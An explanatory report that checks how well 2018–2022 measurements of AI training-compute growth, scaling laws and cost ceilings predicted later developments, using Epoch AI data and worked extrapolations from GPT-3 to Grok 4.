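# How well AI progress measurements from 2018–2022 predicted later developments

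## What was measured between 2018 and 2022, and how can the forecasts be scored?

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers, many of them at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, published measurements of progress in artificial intelligence. Some estimated how fast the computation used to train the largest AI systems was growing. Others estimated how much computation better methods saved, or how steadily the errors of language models shrank as the models grew. Several of the researchers offered these measurements to governments as a way to anticipate later developments, and some laws and company policies now depend on the same quantities. Enough time has passed to compare the measurements with what happened.

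### The quantities

These systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The connection strengths are called parameters, or weights in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

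The loss is the average error over many such guesses, where the error on each guess is −log *p* and *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 0.14. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero because text is never fully predictable.

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the final run that produces a model. It excludes earlier failed attempts and small experiments, as well as the computation used to run the model after training. Because the totals are so large, researchers often count in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

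Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which is called pre-training. Later stages, called post-training, shape its behaviour and reasoning. The computation the model uses to produce answers once it is in use is called inference compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and from more data and compute in pre-training. The measurements of 2018 to 2022 belong to that earlier period.

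### Five measurements

The series begins with *AI and compute*, an OpenAI post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published on 16 May 2018. They estimated the training compute of well-known systems and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks, was near the low end of that range, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was at the high end.

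*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that loss fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data or compute increased, based on models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, as long as neither data nor compute was the limiting factor. The paper also gave a simple rule for estimating training compute, about six FLOP per parameter per token.

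Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared how much compute different networks needed to match AlexNet's performance. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. Algorithmic efficiency, the saving in compute for a given result, had therefore doubled about every 16 months on this task.

In February 2022, a group based mostly at universities revisited the 2018 post's analysis with far more data. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. They found that compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months after it. They also identified a group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months.

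A month later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examined how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data. The team trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, whereas Kaplan's group had advised putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. To test this conclusion, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and compared it with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The two models used similar amounts of training compute, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher by the six-FLOP shortcut. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

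### From doubling times to yearly growth

Most of these results are doubling times, which are easy to misjudge. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of 3.4 months therefore means about 3.5 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of a little over 11. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, which is about fivefold growth a year.

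| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× | Compute of the largest training runs, 2012–2018 |
| 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,000× | Compute of frontier language models since 2020 |
| 9.9 months | 2.3× | about 67× | Compute of very large models, late 2015–2022 |
| 16 months | 1.7× | about 13× | Algorithmic efficiency at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 |
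| 24 months | 1.4× | about 6× | Moore's law, the historical pace of computer chips |

Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives about 70 times as much growth as one of 5.2 months. The 2018 post first gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is why writers in 2018 quote that figure. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original figure. OpenAI later changed it to 3.4, which adds some 40 percent to a five-year extrapolation.

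### Why the researchers thought policymakers needed the numbers

Amodei and Hernandez attributed AI progress to better algorithms, more data and more compute. They wrote that algorithms and data are hard to track, but compute is "unusually quantifiable". They measured the compute used in a single training run, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because they thought it was most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. OpenAI argued that in many domains, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance.

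The researchers had a substantive reason to track compute, but they also tracked it because it was easy to measure. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged this too, calling compute the "most readily quantified factor". Starting with what is easy to measure is sensible, but stopping there is risky, because the easiest input to count may not be the one that matters most. For example, the appendix to the 2018 post lists important results that used little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models. That work used an estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days, while AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860, some 20,000 times as much.

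OpenAI argued for telling governments about such trends because responsible policymaking requires foresight, and people should get ahead of the trends instead of reacting late. It held that even a reasonable potential for rapid gains in capability makes it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use at once. In a later addendum, which extended the data back to 1959, OpenAI argued more specifically that policymakers should consider more funding for academic AI research, because some kinds of it were becoming much more expensive.

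In April 2018, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a House subcommittee that the rate of AI progress shapes the environment in which governments make policy (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He proposed that one federal agency lead the measurement of AI, and suggested the standards institute NIST. Two years later, Hernandez and Brown justified their own work in a similar way, arguing that experts disagreed massively about how much progress to expect, and that measurements could ground the dispute in evidence as policymakers and others decided how much money and attention to give the field.

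### Three tests

A published growth rate can succeed or fail in three separate ways, and the verdicts need not agree.

1. Was the number right for the period it covered?
2. Did its extrapolation hold?
3. Did it support the policy conclusions that people drew from it?

The accuracy of the 2018–2022 measurements depends mostly on which systems the researchers counted, and less on errors in the individual estimates. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three for each system. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, and a threefold error at one end adds or removes only 1.6 of them, which would move the doubling time from 3.4 months to somewhere between 3.1 and 3.7. The choice of systems can move it much further. The 2018 trend was based on 15 systems, by the count of Sevilla and colleagues. Their own ten-month doubling time for very large models is based on 16 and has an uncertainty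 range of roughly 8 to 17 months. They warned that the apparent slowdown among these models might be noise, and said they were not confident in how they had separated very large models from the rest.

Extrapolations have to be scored separately from measurements, because a rate can be exactly right for 2012 to 2018 and useless for 2019. They also have to be attributed to whoever made them. Hernandez and Brown called the question of whether their trends would continue "out of scope", because a credible forecast takes substantial work and they would rather avoid it than do it badly. If a reader in 2020 extended the 16-month doubling to 2026 and was wrong, that error should be counted against the reader.

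A policy conclusion can still hold if the trend behind it fails. The advice to fund academic research, for example, depends on compute-heavy research outgrowing university budgets, and compute growth of fivefold a year would cause that almost as surely as elevenfold growth. Conversely, a government might base a rule on an accurate figure for training compute, then find that the capabilities it worried about came from other sources.

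### Observations, hedges and forecasts

The 2018 post is the hardest of these documents to score because it reports a trend and gives reasons it might continue, but does not predict that it will. OpenAI listed new chips designed for AI, better ways of running many chips in parallel, and a world hardware budget of a trillion dollars a year, when the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions. It said the trend could last several more years given enough economic incentive, but that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. Amodei and Hernandez concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term", but also that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue".

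A slowdown in 2019 would not by itself count against this hedged observation. Someone who gave the trend a 30 percent chance of continuing could have agreed with both sentences, and so could someone who gave it an 80 percent chance. The fair way to score a hedged observation is to check it against the period it describes, then ask whether the reasons for the hedge were good given what people knew at the time. Scorers should not mark it wrong if the trend later changed, or credit it as a successful forecast if the trend continued, because it was worded to avoid predicting either.

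OpenAI was soon less cautious outside the post. On 26 June 2018, six weeks after it appeared, co-founder and chief technology officer Greg Brockman described the 3.5-month doubling to a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives and added, "we expect this to continue for the next five years". He said existing hardware technologies would be enough. This is a forecast with a rate and an end date. He compared the growth so far to a phone battery's life going from one day to 800 years, and said five more years would take it to 100 million years. That is a further factor of 125,000, close to the 145,000 that a 3.5-month doubling gives over five years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's training compute, the forecast implies a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the middle of 2023.

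In the written version, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman also expected the trend to continue, but for the five-year period he predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year". Doubling each year would arguably satisfy that prediction, but it would fall short of the spoken forecast by a factor of several thousand.

Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the spoken claim "a bold prediction" and calculated how long anyone could pay for the trend to continue. Compute per run was growing about tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. From that starting point, a private company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment could keep up with the trend for roughly 3.5 to 4.5 years,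 and a government spending $200 billion could do so for five or six. A thousandfold improvement from specialised hardware would add another three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years without a drastic change in the economy. Because these are upper bounds, an early end to the trend would be consistent with Carey's forecast but would contradict Brockman's.

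The scaling papers forecast how a given model would perform, not how much companies would spend. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger language models to perform better than those of 2020, but did not say when. Hoffmann and colleagues made a forecast that was much easier to prove wrong. They predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be about four times smaller than Gopher and trained on about four times as many tokens, then tested this by training a model with that budget.

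## Did training compute keep doubling every 3.4 months?

No, the 3.4-month figure described the largest well-known training runs between 2012 and 2017 fairly well, but growth slowed at about the time OpenAI published it, in May 2018. Since then, the compute used in the largest runs has still grown four- or fivefold a year, compared with more than elevenfold at the earlier rate. If the earlier rate had continued, the largest training run by the middle of 2025 would have been nearly 200 times larger than any that outsiders know of.

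### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI had two ways to estimate a system's training compute. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, the researchers counted the arithmetic directly:

training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

In a forward pass, the network computes an answer for one example. In the backward pass that follows, the training program works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The factor of 3 in the formula covers both passes, and the factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations.

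Where the paper lacked those details, they worked from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that it reaches in practice. Based on its own experience, OpenAI usually assumed 33 percent utilisation for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most researchers train neural networks, and 17 percent for ordinary processors.

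The AlexNet paper gives enough information for both methods. The network needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image and was trained for 90 passes over 1.2 million images. That comes to a little under 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which OpenAI recorded as 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. Training ran for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. Using the hardware method with 33 percent utilisation, OpenAI got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

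The two methods agree less closely for other systems, but they never differ by much. They give 0.098 and 0.12 for the image network VGG, and 0.30 and 0.25 for the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2. The widest gap among the published pairs is 22 against 31, for Google's neural architecture search experiment. OpenAI also confirmed most of its estimates with the people who had built the systems. Its claim to be accurate within a factor of two or three therefore looks believable, and the estimates are perhaps even more accurate than that.

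A few estimates took more guesswork. OpenAI knew what hardware was used for the research version of Google's neural machine translation system, but wanted a figure for the production version. That version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it must have taken 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. The true figure could be three times higher or lower.

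OpenAI chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to make an estimate. The resulting line describes the published work that used the most compute each year and is weak evidence about typical research.

Some of the biggest entries were also unusual training runs. The architecture search trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, and OpenAI counted their combined compute. AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in the data, used most of its compute to simulate the games of Go that supplied its training examples. It also came near the end of the period, where a single extreme point most affects the slope of a fitted line.

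### The break around 2018

OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in May 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than one doubling in 31 months, while the 2018 rate would have produced nine.

The compute used in the largest known training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, then less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. If the 2018 trend had continued, the largest run in the spring of 2021 would have used roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues gave a somewhat higher estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute than OpenAI had, and in their data no system exceeded it until August 2021.

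OpenAI's later addendum could not show this, because it included no system newer than AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero.

The 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues compared its data with OpenAI's result for the same period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. Using 31 systems, about twice as many as OpenAI, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The uncertainty range of 2.8 to 6.2 months includes OpenAI's figure of 3.4, so OpenAI's measurement was sound for the years it covered.

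Over the longer period from September 2012 to February 2022, the doubling time across 93 systems was 5.7 months. For the part after December 2017 alone, it was 4.5 months. Growth comes out slower over the whole period than in either part because a single line fitted to all the systems has to span a drop between the two parts. The line fitted to the earlier systems ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line fitted to the later ones starts at about 5 × 10^19.

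Sevilla and colleagues offered two readings. A single trend may have slowed at the end of 2017. Alternatively, a group of very large, much better funded systems may have split off from the rest in late 2015, and OpenAI's line was so steep because it mixed the two groups. On the second reading, training compute for ordinary systems did not slow down, since it doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards. Sevilla and colleagues preferred this reading, partly because a single trend fitted the years after 2017 poorly.

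Compute growth for the largest models slowed under both readings. Even when the very large systems are treated as a separate group, their doubling time rose sharply, from 3.0 months up to AlphaZero to 8.7 months after it. The 3.0-month figure comes from only seven systems, so its exact value is unreliable.

In 2024, Epoch AI, which treats the 2022 paper as its own earlier work, revisited the question using training compute estimates for 333 models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 previously. It now defined a frontier model as one among the ten largest by training compute when released. Frontier training compute grew an average of 5.3-fold a year over the whole period, but a line with a bend fitted the data much better than a straight one. Epoch randomly resampled the data 1,000 times to test how far this result depended on particular models, and the bent line fitted better each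 time.

The growth rate of frontier compute changed around the beginning of 2018, although Epoch's range for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019. After the change, frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year, doubling every 5.8 months.

### Why the estimates differ

The 4.2-fold estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Master. With both included, growth after 2018 is 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Two models out of hundreds can change the estimate this much because they used far more compute than other systems at the time. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much as any earlier system in the data of Sevilla and colleagues, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year.

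The effect of the two systems also depends on when the analyst is writing. In 2018 they made growth look faster because they pulled up the end of the trend line, but by 2024 they made later growth look slower because they raised the starting point for that period.

The AlphaGo systems could reasonably be left out, since Epoch called them non-central examples of modern machine learning and no other developer was then using compute on that scale. But AlphaGo Zero was the endpoint of OpenAI's 2018 trend, so it is hard to leave out when testing whether that trend continued. Epoch also tried fits that allow a sudden jump at the break as well as a change of slope, and these gave 4.4-fold annual growth with the AlphaGo systems and 4.8-fold without them. All four estimates, with or without the AlphaGo systems, are far below elevenfold.

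The growth estimate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. In 2022 the researchers classed a model as large-scale if it stood well above the average for its two-year period. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, compared with 5.3-fold under the top-ten rule. Epoch changed the definition because the old one was more sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute. The size of the top group has little effect, since any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.1-fold and 5.5-fold.

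Estimates of the growth rate differ most when they cover only one kind of system. The compute used to train notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, not far below OpenAI's old rate. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the game-playing and image systems that then used the most compute. They caught up around mid-2020, at about the time of GPT-3, and the compute used to train the largest language models has since grown about fivefold a year.

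Training compute for OpenAI's main GPT models grew 10.9-fold a year, doubling every 3.5 months. Epoch gives this figure little weight because it comes from five models and its range runs from 4-fold to 63-fold. A reader who followed only those models could easily have concluded that the 2018 trend had continued.

| Systems counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
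| All milestone systems | September 2012–December 2017 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
| All milestone systems | September 2012–February 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Top ten by compute | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Top ten, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Top ten, with the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |
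| Top ten language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |

Every row with a doubling time under four months covers either a period that ends at the end of 2017 or a field that was catching up from a low starting point.

### Why growth slowed

Catching up may explain the original trend as well. Epoch AI suggests that there was a "compute overhang" between 2010 and 2018, meaning that experiments were small compared with the hardware researchers could already get. Once developers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed to the pace at which companies could provide them.

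OpenAI's worked examples fit this account quite well. AlexNet took two GPUs and less than a week, while the architecture search, about four years later, took 800 GPUs and four weeks. By the hardware method, the search used about 5,300 times as much compute, with 400 times as many chips running for five times as long, each 2.7 times as fast. Measured in doublings, about 70 percent of the growth came from using more chips. An organisation that already has a large stock of GPUs can choose to use 800 instead of two, but another 400-fold increase would have required 320,000.

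OpenAI also attributed the growth mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel, and secondarily to faster hardware. This was one of its reasons for thinking the trend could continue. On the overhang account, it is a reason to doubt that, because the easy increases in the number of chips used can happen only once.

Epoch said that it did not have enough information to tell what had caused the slowdown, and that it was not confident in this explanation. There is at least some evidence against it: AlphaGo Zero used 16 times as much compute as the supposed 10^22 FLOP barrier in 2017, so at least one company already had the hardware to go well beyond it. Companies may have lacked a reason to spend so much on a single model for the next few years. Both explanations could be true, and we cannot distinguish between them from the compute estimates alone.

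### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Grok 4

GPT-3 is a convenient starting point for an extrapolation because it was the largest language model of its time and its training compute, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, is well documented. GPT-4 followed 34 months later, in March 2023. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have doubled ten times in that period, growing by a factor of 1,024 to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and the length of the training run that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extrapolation is too high by a factor of about 15.

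xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 62 months after GPT-3. At the 2018 rate, training compute would have doubled 18.2 times by then, to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and lists it as the largest known training run. The extrapolation is too high by a factor of nearly 200.

| Assumed growth from GPT-3 | GPT-4's date (March 2023) | Grok 4's date (July 2025) |
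|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 5× a year | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Doubling every 5.7 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| 4× a year | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| Doubling every 9.9 months | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| **Estimated actual compute** | **2 × 10^25** | **5 × 10^26** |

Both models' training compute falls between the amounts predicted by fourfold and fivefold annual growth. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, the same as Epoch's figure for frontier models after 2018.

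For GPT-4, this success is partly circular. Epoch made the same calculation in a 2024 analysis, but it already knew about GPT-4 when it chose its growth rates. Epoch acknowledged the problem and worked out that the data available in June 2020 supported growth of about threefold to sevenfold a year, which would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes GPT-4's compute but spans nearly a factor of ten. Grok 4 is a better test, because it came out more than a year after Epoch recommended four- to fivefold annual growth as the baseline for expectations.

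The two rows based on the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues are more surprising. The paper's rate for all milestone systems, a doubling every 5.7 months, comes within about 15 percent of both estimates. Its separate rate for very large models, a doubling every 9.9 months, gives a projection for July 2025 that is too low by a factor of more than 20. A policymaker in 2022 who cared about the largest models would naturally have picked the second rate. Sevilla and colleagues did warn that the slow growth among these models might be noise, and that warning proved more useful than the rate itself. Anyone who used this rate instead of OpenAI's replaced a large overestimate with a smaller but still serious underestimate.

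Brockman's spoken forecast to Congress was less accurate than any row in the table because it started from AlphaGo Zero and included the years before GPT-3, when training compute was flat. GPT-4, the largest known training run in mid-2023, used about a thousandth of the compute that the forecast implied.

The error can also be measured as a delay. Extrapolating the 2018 rate from GPT-3 gives a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2023. The first known run of that size was Grok 3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, about two years later than forecast. The delay grows with time. The old trend gives 9 × 10^28 FLOP for July 2025, but at 4.2-fold growth a year, a run that large would not arrive until early 2029. Being two years early might do little harm to a government deciding when to have rules in place, but an error of a factor of 200 makes the forecast useless for deciding how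 large a run to expect within a budget period.

### The current rate

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that compute for the five largest has increased by a factor of about 10,000. Its summary of findings gives a range of four- to sixfold a year. The 2018 figure, a doubling every 3.4 months, equals about elevenfold a year, far above that range.

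The figure is slightly higher than the 4.2 for growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4, probably because the starting points differ. GPT-3 was far larger than the other language models of early 2020, so a trend fitted to the top five starts lower. It also includes the last stage of the catch-up.

Developers still increase training compute by using more and better chips, but since 2018 they have also trained for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since then to longer runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer at that pace, so Epoch expects that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

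The fivefold rate may not have held since Grok 4. If the largest run had kept growing at that rate, a model trained with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP would exist by December 2026, but nobody outside the companies can identify one. Such a model may exist without a compute estimate, or growth in the largest runs may have paused. Public data on the largest models have become too sparse to show which.

### How well outsiders can know it

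Compute was easy to measure in 2018 because researchers published the size of their networks, the amount of data and often the hardware, and answered questions about them. But leading developers now usually keep these details secret for competitive reasons.

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that roughly half of the notable models Epoch tracks have no compute figure, and that the gaps are mostly at the frontier. None of the models that have led the field over time has a compute figure from its developer. Of those released in the past year, almost none has even a rough outside estimate. OpenAI's 2018 rule of counting only systems with enough published information would now exclude most of the models that the trend is supposed to describe.

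The remaining estimates vary widely in quality. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a data page built on Epoch's database, Epoch still prefers to count operations and otherwise estimates compute from hardware, much as OpenAI did. When it can do neither, it may infer compute from what the training run cost or how well the model performs. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90 percent sure that the true value is within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, warns that the indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

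Estimated training compute doubled about 10.7 times in the 62 months from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or once every 5.8 months. If the estimate for Grok 4 were off by up to a factor of three, the true doubling time would be between 5.1 and 6.8 months. If it were off by up to a factor of 30, the range would be 4 to nearly 11 months. The conclusion that growth slowed is therefore much more certain than any particular figure for the current rate, because even a 30-fold underestimate would not bring the doubling time down to 3.4 months.

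Fitting a line through many models reduces the effect of independent errors in the compute estimates, because some will be too high and others too low. It does not correct a mistake that analysts make about all the secretive companies, and the way they estimate undisclosed figures makes such a mistake a real risk.

When developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, Epoch AI estimates it from other evidence. In its 2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, only Inflection-2 has a figure marked as directly reported by the developer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch started from a comment by its developer, Anthropic, that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It concluded that the run had used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and entered 3.4 × 10^25, close to the geometric mean of those bounds. For several other models, including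 GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus, it inferred compute from benchmark scores.

Epoch uses the benchmark method to estimate a model's training compute when it is unknown. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating training compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that would normally produce the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across all available benchmarks.

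To test the method, Epoch hid the known compute of some models and used the method to estimate it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 3.0 × 10^24, but for DeepSeek-v2 the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

An average error of 2.2 is tolerable for a growth trend. But these estimates assume a relation between compute and performance, so they can't be used to test whether more compute leads to better performance. Any model placed this way will fall close to the expected curve, whatever its developers did. This limitation matters because OpenAI tracked compute for its link to performance.

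These estimates are also likely to be too high for newer models. As algorithms improve, a newer model reaches a given score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overstate how much the newer one used. Epoch tried to limit this error by fitting only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave up on the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others and probably used less compute than its scores would suggest. If the overestimates grow over time, compute will appear to grow faster than it does.

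The method fails for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This takes extra compute, so their scores don't reflect training alone. Epoch therefore gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said only that they probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Analysts also can't assume that each new flagship used more training compute than the last, since GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

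Outsiders do seem to have overestimated training compute for at least one company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Most of those released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and they include models that advanced the frontier of capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the total includes post-training.

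Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed outside estimates of model sizes, replied there that he had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He thinks McCandlish's statement covers some of these models. If so, Nesov's estimate for them was at least three times too high. He also pointed out that McCandlish said "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

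Some of the most capable models of 2026 therefore used less than a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which was more than a year older. This is consistent with the fivefold trend, which covers the models with the most compute, whoever makes them. In 2018 it was natural to treat "largest" and "most capable" as nearly the same thing, and that was much of the reason people were interested in the growth rate. By 2026 an analyst has to say whether a trend describes the largest models or the most capable ones.

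FLOP has also become a less consistent unit. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of numerical precision, and acknowledged that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. Epoch's database counts them the same way. Developers can now train with lower-precision numbers, which chips process faster. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips run an 8-bit format 4.4 times as fast as the usual 16-bit one, compared with only twice as fast on older chips. A developer that switches formats can report several times as many FLOP from the same number of chips, though each operation is less precise. Nesov's revision included the assumption that Anthropic had trained in 16-bit numbers after all.

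Most of these problems would shrink if companies published the compute totals they already have. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to do so routinely, to help separate the gains due to scale from those due to better algorithms. Bachler argues for a legal requirement for the same reason, noting that chip factories and power supplies limit the speed of progress much more if it comes mainly from compute than if it comes mainly from better methods.

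In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how the pre-training loss of its models had fallen over time. Anthropic published similar data a month later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Jared Kaplan, who also led the 2020 scaling-law paper, remarks that labs rarely share this kind of data. The curves show loss over time but not the compute behind each point, so they cannot extend the training-compute series that OpenAI began in 2018.

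## Did rising costs and chip shortages stop the growth, as forecast in 2022?

Rising costs and chip shortages made it impossible to keep doubling training compute every 3.4 months, but they did not stop the growth. Companies found the money and the chips, and the compute used in the largest runs still grew four- or fivefold a year. Forecasters in 2018 and 2022 were right that the old pace could not last, but the 2022 forecast was wrong that growth would stop.

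### Carey's ceiling

Carey's 2018 limit of 3.5 to 10 more years depends on a starting cost and a ceiling on spending. AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but Carey thought it cost Google about a tenth of that. Carey started from $10 million to allow for earlier experiments. The $200 billion ceiling for a government was 1 percent of US GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took. The $20 billion ceiling for a company was roughly the whole research and development budget of Amazon or Google.

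The company ceiling assumes that budgets stay about where they are. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, updated Carey's figures and gave companies about 2.5 more years. It argued that even this was probably too long, because firms would be reluctant to take money from other research. It added in a footnote that this could be wrong if firms kept raising their total budgets, as Amazon and Google were already doing.

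The trend ended long before anyone reached either limit. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, about a fortieth of Carey's limit for a company. The forecast was correct as an upper bound, but the trend did not end because training became unaffordable in Carey's sense.

Carey's assumption that compute would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years was also accurate. If AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $3 million, as Carey estimated, the cost per operation fell about 19-fold between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, or tenfold every six years.

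### One model for the price of the US economy

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, published a more detailed calculation. Their report, *AI and Compute*, named after OpenAI's post, extended the 3.4-month doubling trend to estimate when nobody could afford to continue it.

The 2022 forecast based its costs on the price of renting TPUs, Google's own AI chips. At full speed, a TPU took about 57 hours to perform one petaflop/s-day of computation, which cost about $450. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million to train, though the forecast put the likely figure closer to $4.6 million. It deliberately used low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem. Even so, the growth trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would be trained with just over a million petaflop/s-days,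 at a cost of more than $450 million.

If costs doubled every 3.4 months, a single model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme by October 2024, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

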